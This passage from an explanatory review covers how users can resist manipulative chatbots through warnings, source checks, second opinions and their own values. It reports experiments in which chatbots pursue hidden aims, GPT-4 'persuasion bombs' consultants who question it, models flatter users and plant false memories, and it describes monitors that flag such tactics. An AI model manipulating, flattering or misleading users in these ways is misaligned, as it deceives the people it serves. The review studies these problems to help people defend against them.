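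The groups were too small to show that requiring a reply to the alert does harm. Based on the published averages, the true difference between the two kinds of alert could plausibly range from 1 point in favour of the mandatory reply to about 20 points against it. The result gives designers no reason to require a reply, but a larger experiment could still find that doing so helps or hurts.

People with dismissible alerts saw about 13 of them in 28 replies, and roughly a third were false alarms, on replies that were not scripted to be manipulative. Compliance still fell, and the false alarms may have contributed if frequent alerts made people wary of the chatbot in general.

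*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed form of disclosure. In the study, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which displayed a notice after the chatbot's third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply, and users could open it to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the aim behind it.

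People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. People who used DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, though their willingness to act on its advice fell by a smaller amount.

This result shows what disclosure can achieve with almost perfect information. The tags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. No outside monitor would see that plan. When Smith and colleagues asked a separate language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with two human judges barely more often than chance. The judges agreed only moderately with each other. AI Watchdog's detector did better, but the tactics in that study were scripted and easier to recognise.

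Smith and colleagues also sorted the 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote by type of response. The last column of the table shows how strongly using each type was associated with moving towards the chatbot's aim. A negative number means people who responded that way more often tended to move less.

| Response | Share of messages | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | 40.5% | 0.28 |
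| Disputed the content | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirected the chatbot or refused a request | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Expressed doubt, discomfort or anger | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% | −0.08 |

Users disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Some demanded citations or other options. One complained that it had offered only one option and seemed to be steering them towards it. The correlations do not show that arguing back protects people, because those who were unconvinced anyway had more to object to. The correlation for questioning motives is also indistinguishable from zero, and the one for redirecting the chatbot disappeared in a second analysis.

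### Why the "Sponsored" labels did so little

In Salvi and colleagues' sponsored-books experiment, a warning combined with labels removed only about a sixth of the gap between the persuading chatbot and the neutral one. Allowing for sampling error, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about a third. Chance may therefore explain part of the contrast with politics, but the experiments also differed in several ways that could matter.

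People in the political experiments already had an opinion, so they could discount what the chatbot said and keep their opinion. Readers choosing from a catalogue of thousands of books had no earlier choice to keep. There is some evidence against this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked differently for people with different initial views, and DISARM also worked on topics people were unsure about.

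A better explanation may be that a warning gives users a reason to distrust the praise but no information about the alternatives. A reader who discounted the chatbot's praise for a sponsored book still had no reason to want one of the other books. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants could look up both hotels' ratings and prices, and the alerts had a large effect. Similarly, people who discuss a political issue have usually heard something from the other side.

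The measurements also differ, because an opinion can shift partway along a scale, while a reader either chooses a book or doesn't. Suppose a reader would prefer a rival book by 3 points on some scale of liking, and the chatbot's praise adds 10 points to the sponsored one. If a warning halves the effect of the praise to 5 points, the reader still chooses the sponsored book, even though the warning worked as well as it did in politics.

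The wording may also matter, since Orchinik and Rand described how a chatbot might select its evidence, which a "Sponsored" label does not do. Readers also had little to lose by following the promotion.

The explanation least favorable to warnings is that some participants reported resisting because they guessed that the researchers expected it. Such people can easily adjust an opinion rating, but may be less willing to give up a book they want. Orchinik and Rand included a donation decision in their first experiment, but averaged it with four opinion questions. Showing book buyers Orchinik and Rand's warning instead of the "Sponsored" label would help separate these explanations.

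### Who would give the warning

The researchers controlled what appeared on screen in all these experiments, but in ordinary use the operator does. Sara's bank could omit a warning, bury it, or word it to reassure her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the operator reports, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The European Union's AI Act now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but this kind of label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Publishing the instructions given to the model would not reveal a bias the bank had trained into the model.

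Somebody other than the chatbot's operator, such as a school, a consumer group or a web browser maker, could give a general warning. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, knowing which way the chatbot would argue gave people no detectable benefit, so whoever writes the warning may not need to know what a particular operator is doing. But participants saw the warning immediately before the conversation, and it may have less effect if people hear it in a classroom weeks earlier.

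Independent monitors like AI Watchdog also raise privacy concerns because they must read every message. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82 per cent of respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want future versions to run on the user's own device, but the one they tested sent conversations to a server they controlled. They also note that its alerts changed people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation. The owner of such a tool could use it to steer people, so it would need auditing too.

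### Honest advice and repeated warnings

A warning might halve the influence of every chatbot, including honest ones. All of Orchinik and Rand's participants talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, so the experiments didn't test how the warning affects neutral advice or accurate persuasion, such as debunking a conspiracy theory. The small change in overall trust in AI is encouraging, but people can trust AI in general and still reject good advice from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted only how often people followed manipulative recommendations, so people who saw alerts may also have rejected good recommendations without the study detecting it.

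Guo and colleagues offer the best evidence that training can leave belief in true claims intact. People's average belief in these claims was almost identical with every briefing, at 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7. For language models given the same briefings, however, the wording mattered. A briefing on the tactics lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82, but the ratings rose when the briefing included a reminder that persuasion does not prove a claim false. Language models are a poor stand-in for people, but such a reminder is easy to include in a warning.

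Warnings may also lose their effect through habituation, the tendency to stop responding to a signal after seeing it many times. Research on computer security warnings has found that people habituate to them, but more slowly when the warnings vary in appearance. Nobody knows how quickly this would happen with chatbots, because every warning experiment described here lasted a single session. People could soon start scrolling past a notice at the top of every chat. They might start ignoring AI Watchdog's alerts even sooner, because those appeared on nearly half of all replies.

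Showing warnings only for costly decisions, such as Sara's transfer into the fund, would limit how many she sees. But the warning would arrive after the chatbot had made most of its case. DISARM reduced the shift in beliefs even though it first appeared after three manipulative replies, which suggests that a late warning can still help. Nobody has tested a warning that appears only when the user is about to pay.

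## What checking the output can and cannot catch

A warning may make Sara doubt the bank's chatbot, but to find out whether the fund suits her, she has to check the answer. She can open the sources it cites, consult independent ones, ask another AI system the same question, or ask the chatbot to justify itself. These checks catch different problems, and people seldom do even the easiest one.

### Opening the cited source

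Suppose the chatbot tells Sara that the fund has grown by 9 per cent a year and links to a fact sheet. She opens the link, finds the figure, reads the text around it, and checks who published the page and when. These checks can expose an invented reference, an old figure, or a real page that does not support the claim. Here they would also show her that the bank wrote the fact sheet.

Chatbots' references vary a lot in quality. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, scored the accuracy, relevance, authority and other qualities of 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025. References from ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48 out of 20, while those from Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS averaged 11.65. Some references led to dead pages or cited works that did not exist.

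Few people check an AI summary against its sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 per cent of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. This gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in the type of search, but they could not show that the summaries caused it. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, need no checking.

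Surveys about chatbots give higher figures. For the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), people in 27 countries and territories said how often they click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, but 42 per cent of those users said they always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Among all respondents, the share was 4 per cent. In a British study for a publishers' trade body, described in Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026), 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response.

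People probably overstate how often they check. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge whether chatbots' answers were accurate, which should have encouraged them to open the references. But the students clicked on only about 12 per cent of ChatGPT's references, and fewer of the other chatbots'. Most were still satisfied with the answers. Using these tools more often does not seem to make people check more. Reeves reports that about a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode once a month went no further than its answer, compared with almost 40 per cent of daily users. Regular use may make people complacent, or easily satisfied people may use it more.

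People who do check a chatbot's answers often ignore the links it gives them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which web pages 199 people opened while answering six factual questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot had instructions to link to its sources every time, but those links accounted for only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages participants visited. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything about the answer itself.

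### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means judging a claim by leaving the page or chat and checking independent sources. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew drew attention to the habit after watching professional fact-checkers, who quickly left an unfamiliar website and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it. Students and historians tended to stay on the site and judge it by its contents.

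Sara would leave the bank's chat and search for the fund's name with a word such as "charges" or "complaints". She would skip results from the bank and from sites that earn commission on sales, then compare what a regulator, a consumer group and a financial newspaper say. This can reveal a conflict of interest or an omitted fact that she might not find by following the chatbot's links.

But searching can also make people more likely to believe something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. The researchers encouraged or required some of them to search online first. In every experiment, searching increased the share of people who believed false or misleading articles, by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points. In one experiment,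 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large for articles published three to six months earlier, to which fact-checkers had had time to respond.

The likely cause is what Aslett and colleagues call data voids, subjects on which a search engine finds little reliable information. Publishers of false stories often copy one another, so a search may find several pages that seem to confirm the claim. In the last experiment, a browser plug-in recorded people's search results. People whose results included at least 10 per cent unreliable news sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched, but those who saw only very reliable sites were not.

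The wording of a search strongly affected its results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 per cent of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches that included that phrase, 63 per cent returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline or address.

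Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the last. People may become more inclined to believe a story once they find other pages about it. But in a smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the web. So Sara is better off searching in her own words. If the chatbot warns her about "silent savings erosion", searching for that phrase may lead her to other people selling investments, while a search for the fund's charges is more likely to find a neutral comparison.

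Aslett and colleagues ran their experiments before Google added AI summaries to its search results. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 60 per cent of searches beginning with a question word produced an AI summary. Someone who leaves a chatbot to check its answer on Google may therefore see another AI's answer first.

### Asking another AI system

To get a useful second opinion, Sara should ask another company's chatbot a fresh question, such as how the fund compares with a deposit account. If she pastes in the bank's answer instead, she passes on the bank's selection of facts. The other chatbot doesn't receive the bank's instructions, so a clear difference between the two answers may reveal that the bank's chatbot was steering her.

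A second system is less useful for catching honest mistakes, because AI models tend to make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

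*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Choosing more accurate models does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to share wrong answers if they came from the same developer, and also if both were accurate.

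Agreement between chatbots is clearly weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that two chatbots each get 10 per cent of questions wrong, and that every question has three wrong options. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they share has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrong. Now suppose that when one chatbot is wrong, the other is also wrong 60 per cent of the time, and that they then choose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. That chance rises to about 6 per cent. The 10 and 60 per cent are invented for illustration.

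In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot answered three questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. Participants who consulted more AI sources did better when the chatbot was right, but not detectably better when it was wrong. Checking with a second AI system therefore seems to have helped people accept correct answers more than it helped them reject false ones. Visiting more ordinary web pages had no detectable link with accuracy in either case. These are correlations, and people may have searched most when they were already confused.

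### Asking the chatbot to justify itself

The quickest check is to ask for evidence in the same chat. Sara can ask the chatbot for its calculation, its assumptions and what would change its recommendation. This may expose an arithmetic mistake or a contradiction. But the answers come from the same system, with the same instructions, and challenging it can lead to more persuasion.

Researchers saw this happen when consultants from Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, while *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) reports 72, probably counting only those who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the replies.

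When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts to build rapport. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and blamed the consultant for not supplying financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

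Checking works less well when the model answers each challenge with more statistics and reassurance, because the user then has more to check. The consultants were looking for errors, but the extra material could make the original answer seem better supported than it was. A user may also give in because she is tired. Walsh repeats the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to ask the model for neutral, academic answers.

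There are reasons not to read too much into the study. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, points out that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable view.

In other experiments, models had the opposite problem and gave way too easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models sided with the challenger 84.5 per cent of the time after a casual but confident objection, and 56.1 per cent after a fully reasoned one. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that, on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4o kept its correct answer in only 27 per cent of cases after three rounds of misleading arguments.

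Users therefore learn little about whether a chatbot was right from seeing it insist or back down. If Sara says confidently that the fund has no exit fee, the chatbot may agree with her even if there is one. If she asks for a reason to leave her savings where they are, it may follow the bank's instructions and defend the fund. New evidence that she can confirm elsewhere is more useful than either reaction.

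### When a check is worth the cost

People cannot check everything, and the effort checking takes affects whether they try. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied people solving mazes with a simulated AI. Earlier research had found that explaining an AI's answers did not stop people from accepting wrong ones. In their study, explanations did help when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use, because reading the explanation then took less effort than solving the maze. When the explanation was harder to understand, people again relied on the AI too much. They relied on it less when they could earn a larger bonus for a correct answer.

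Not checking can therefore be a sensible choice. A check is worth making when:

chance of error × loss if the error goes unnoticed × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

The next table applies this rule to two decisions, using invented numbers. The check takes ten minutes of the user's time, valued at $20 an hour.

| | Choosing a book | Choosing a medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advice is wrong | 0.3 | 0.02 |
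| Loss if it is wrong | $5 | $2,000 |
| Chance that the check finds the error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected benefit of checking | $0.75 | $20 |
| Cost of checking | $3.33 | $3.33 |

The medical advice is worth checking even though it is probably right. The book advice is 15 times as likely to be wrong, but it isn't worth ten minutes of checking. At these probabilities, a check is worthwhile only if a bad choice would cost more than about $22 for the book or about $333 for the treatment. The rule holds only if finding the error lets someone avoid the whole loss, so a check is worth much less after an irreversible decision.

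Users may apply the rule badly because they cannot judge the chance of error. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which helped them when the chatbot was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Users may also ignore the stakes. The British participants who discussed personal problems with GPT-4o followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice.

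An operator can discourage checking by making it take longer. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot made about 12 substantive, checkable claims in each conversation. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take two hours, worth $40 at the invented rate. Sara would do better to check only the one or two claims that would change her decision if false, such as the fund's return after charges.

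### When every fact is true

The weakest part of the rule is often the chance that a check will find the problem. Suppose ten facts matter to Sara's decision, and the chatbot mentions only the four that favour the fund. The facts in this table are also invented.

| Fact | In the chatbot's answer? |
|---|---|
| The fund grew by 9 per cent a year over the past five years | Yes |
| The deposit account pays 2 per cent a year | Yes |
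| Prices rose by 3 per cent last year | Yes |
| The fund spreads its money across 600 companies | Yes |
| The fund lost 30 per cent in its worst year | No |
| The bank charges 1.8 per cent a year to manage it | No |
| A similar fund elsewhere charges 0.2 per cent | No |
| Leaving within five years costs 4 per cent | No |
| A public scheme protects the deposit but not the fund's value | No |
| The bank earns more if Sara chooses the fund | No |

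Sara could check each of the four claims against a reliable source and find them all correct. The answer would still leave out 60 per cent of what she needs to know. The successful checks might even make matters worse by convincing her that the chatbot is trustworthy.

Costello and colleagues describe this as a difference between local truth, the accuracy of each claim, and global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory under instructions to use only accurate claims, it still had 64 per cent of the effect of the standard version. Costello and colleagues warn that fact-checkers cannot flag a technically accurate claim, and that AI systems designed to detect deception may have the same difficulty. The corrections that reversed conspiracy beliefs in their experiments worked by rebutting false claims, and Sara's chatbot has made no false claims to rebut.

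To find an omission, Sara has to ask about things that aren't in the answer:

- How much could I lose, and what happened in the worst year?
- What will I pay each year, and what will it cost to leave?
- What are the alternatives, and how do they compare over the same period?
- What protection would I give up?
- What would a well-informed person who advised against this say?
- Who earns money if I agree?

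These questions come from common sense rather than an experiment, but together they cover all six missing facts. They work best if Sara writes them down before she opens the chat, because otherwise the chatbot's answer can determine which issues seem relevant to her. An interface with cognitive forcing might give her time to ask them, but it would not supply the answers.

She can put the questions to the bank's chatbot. An honest answer would be useful, and even a vague one would help her decide where to look next. But the chatbot could select its facts again, so she should also take the questions to a regulator's website, an independent adviser or another AI system. A second chatbot may be better at finding omissions than at confirming facts, because it only has to raise a point the first one left out. Even then, nobody can be sure the list of questions is complete. Someone who knows little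 about funds may never think to ask whether a public scheme protects her money.

### When the chatbot changes what users remember

Users also check answers against their own memory, usually without noticing. If Sara remembers reading that the fund has an exit fee, she will question a chatbot that says there isn't one. This protection fails if the conversation changes what she remembers.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 180 people. Each participant read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, then did a short unrelated task. One group received nothing else. The others either read an AI-written summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The AI was honest in half of these groups and mixed a few false details with the facts in the other half. Participants were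 then asked whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten had appeared, and five were false.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people who had used an honest AI. The misleading summary had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance, according to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026). Conversation may make a false detail more memorable because the user has to think about it to reply.

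The experiment had only 36 people in each group, tested their memory straight away, and used articles of no personal importance to them. An earlier experiment suggests the effect can last. In *Conversational AI powered by large language models amplifies false memories*, 200 people watched a video of a crime and answered questions about it, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera near where the robbers had supposedly parked their car, although there was no car. People who discussed their answers with a chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who got no misleading questions, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a written survey. The number of false memories in the chatbot group had not fallen a week later.

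False memories weaken checking because they remove the reason to check. Suppose Sara reads the fund's fact sheet, which mentions the exit fee, and the chatbot later says that, according to the fact sheet, customers can withdraw for free. If she comes to remember reading this herself, the chatbot's claim will seem to match an independent source. In MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, Pataranutaporn says, "People don't usually question their own memory." The lower confidence in true memories also weakens checking, since Sara may believe the chatbot even when she remembers the fee correctly.

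Sara can guard against this by saving the fact sheet and rereading it before she transfers any money. That takes a few minutes, but she has to do it even when she feels sure she remembers what it said.

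## Rejecting content that conflicts with one's values

Holding to her values takes Sara much less effort than checking, which requires her to find sources, think of missing facts and distrust her own memory. Suppose she decided years ago never to risk the money she keeps for emergencies. When the bank's chatbot recommends moving all her savings into the fund, she can refuse without knowing whether its figures are right, what it left out or why it keeps praising the fund. Thirty claims in the fund's favour don't weaken her rule, because none of them is about whether emergency money should be at risk.

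The advice works this well only if Sara's values hold up under persuasion and the content that conflicts with them is the misleading content.

### How well strong views hold up

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists persuasion and guides what people do. People tend to consider their strong attitudes important, feel certain about them and know something about the subject. A moral conviction is an attitude that someone holds as a matter of right and wrong. Good odds might persuade someone who thinks gambling is foolish to try it, but someone who thinks it is wrong has little reason to consider the odds.

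Pressure can also provoke reactance, the irritation and urge to argue that people feel when somebody seems to threaten their freedom to choose. Reactance protects Sara from a pushy chatbot, but not from a charming lie, because the lie doesn't make her feel pressured. A blunt correction can also trigger reactance, even when it is honest.

Much of the evidence on strong views comes from studies in which chatbots argue against conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was given their answers and argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the same model. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control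 group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in the other.

Belief in the theory fell somewhat less among people who cared about it. Among those who rated it as most important to their view of the world, the estimated fall was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4). A different analysis in the same paper put the typical fall for such people at 9.7 points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

These detailed figures predate a correction. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers found that the screening rules described in the paper did not match the ones they used in their analysis. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20 per cent and still lasted two months.

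Feeling certain protected people less than caring did. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments run in the days after the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the Trump experiment, people's initial certainty made no detectable difference to how far their views shifted, and in the Kirk experiment the surest people shifted somewhat more. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud, the firmest believers shifted most. This may be partly because people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down.

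Language models can also shift people's views on political issues that many people moralise. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), conversations with models moved people an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the side the model favoured, with detectable effects on taxes, gun control and immigration. Models explicitly steered towards one side had the largest influence, and models left to their default behaviour had no detectable influence.

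Reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom, gave people little protection against a chatbot's persuasion in one experiment. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot, which some knew was an AI and others believed was a person. Those who knew felt a greater threat to their freedom and saw their partner as less neutral. Their belief still fell by 7 points, though it fell almost twice as far among those who thought they were talking to a person. The difference in perceived neutrality could explain part of this gap, but there was no clear evidence that reactance did. The result also conflicts with Tomaino's finding that people give way more easily to an AI, perhaps because his participants were debating when to exercise and these were debating their health.

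Nearly all this evidence is limited because the chatbots that challenged firm believers mostly argued for the truth, while experiments with misleading chatbots tended to use people with unsettled views. Costello and colleagues had chatbots promote theories that participants were unsure about. In a pilot for DISARM, Smith and colleagues offered people topics on which they felt relatively uncertain. Firm believers may therefore resist lies better than these results suggest.

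### What the filter stops and what it lets through

Sara also thinks of herself as a careful saver. The table shows what happens if she accepts whatever fits that view and rejects whatever conflicts with it.

| | Fits her view | Conflicts with her view |
|---|---|---|
| True | "A public scheme protects your deposit." She is right to accept it. | "Your account pays 2 per cent while prices rise by 3." She is wrong to reject it. |
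| False | "This fund is made for careful people and cannot lose money." She is wrong to accept it. | "Borrow against your house to buy more of the fund. You cannot lose." She is right to reject it. |

Rejecting claims that conflict with her values makes a user's beliefs more accurate only if false claims conflict with those values more often than true ones do. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false, and 60 per cent of each kind fit her values. She accepts 48 true claims and 12 false ones. One in five of the claims she accepts is false, the same proportion as if she had accepted them all.

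If the bank knows what she values and words all 20 false claims to suit her, she accepts 48 true claims and 20 false ones. Then 29 per cent of what she believes is false, and she would have done better with no filter. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever an operator can shape falsehoods to fit the listener. The filter works best against suggestions that are obviously cruel or reckless, which a bank doesn't need to make to sell a fund.

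### Flattery passes the filter

Chatbots often tell users that they are right, partly because training on user approval rewards it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

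In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person's "intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". The person presumably did value tidiness, and GPT-4o praised that value while excusing conduct that went against it.

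Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the writer in one of four disputes where the forum had sided against the writer. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

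| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After disapproval, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after approval.

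People rated replies that told them they were right as 9 to 15 per cent better, trusted the approving AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. Many called it objective, fair or honest. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, they did so about as often as people who got the disapproving version. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence. Age, personality and attitudes to AI made little difference to the main result.

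The comparison overstates the effect of flattery by itself because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live chats, the disapproving model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap may come from a harsh chatbot talking people into feeling guilty. However, Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody can say who was at fault in the disputes discussed in the live chats, either. The imagined disputes are better evidence of error because outsiders had judged them, but participants had no relationship to lose.

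Most of these people would probably say they value fairness and owning up to mistakes. Those values did not help them much, perhaps partly because nothing brought the values to mind. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective, and people cannot use a value to reject advice if the facts it applies to never come up.

People can recognise heavy flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated strongly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones (*d* = 2.32). But the AI Watchdog experiment found that people seldom flag flattery during a task. Flattery may harden opinions as well as excuse conduct. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites Rathje and colleagues, who reported that sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

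### Arguments in the user's own terms

A chatbot can present its own conclusion as following from values the user already holds. Researchers call this moral reframing when the argument appeals to the listener's moral values. If Sara has said that she never wants to be a burden on her children, the chatbot can present the fund as what a responsible parent would choose. The chatbot has only added a link between the fund and a value she already holds, so she finds no conflict when she checks the argument against her values.

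Reframing arguments to fit a person's values does not seem especially powerful, at least in politics. Hopkins and colleagues compared two chatbots that disputed claims of election fraud. One tailored its arguments to the information behind each person's claim, and the other to the person's values. Both reduced belief in the claims more than a neutral conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and neither did significantly better. Reframing also did poorly in the large British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

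In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, the AI changed more rankings when it appealed to people's circumstances and values. Participants probably had no idea which stock suited their values, so the AI could tell them, whereas most voters already have some idea which policies suit theirs. If that explains the difference, Sara is easier to manipulate about an unfamiliar fund than about an election, however firm her values are.

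### What refusing to listen would have cost

The 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that facts can weaken belief in conspiracy theories more than many psychologists expected. Those psychologists expected little effect because believers often have personal reasons to reject evidence against their theory, which may give them a sense of control or bind them to a group. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the believers who heard the case against their theory dropped below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The believers who changed their minds would have gone on believing the theory if they had refused to discuss it.

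Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects in the same direction. This table gives the fall in belief compared with a control conversation, in points out of 100.

| Belief | Extra fall |
|---|---|
| Theory of the person's choice (2024, two experiments) | 16.8 and 12.3 |
| Attempt to kill Trump | 7.0 |
| Killing of Kirk | 7.5 |
| COVID-19, partner labelled as AI | 7.9 |
| COVID-19, partner labelled as human | 13.8 |

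The results for Trump and Kirk are surprising because the chatbot had so few facts to draw on. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging caution while facts were scarce. It still outperformed a list of the known facts by about 6 points in each experiment. The events were highly partisan, yet the researchers found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats.

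Any wider benefit is less certain. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second attempt. But people who had discussed Kirk's death were no less likely than others to believe conspiracy theories about a later church shooting.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, extended the method to other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscience. Belief in these fell by 5 points, and belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10. Unlike in the COVID-19 experiment, it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert. The method also worked on beliefs tied to prejudice. In a study supported by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, the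 conversations durably reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and improved people's opinion of Jews (ADL, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

The effect appears to come mostly from the evidence itself. *Just the facts* varied conversations with 1,297 people in eight ways, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues conclude from that research that relevant facts are the key factor.

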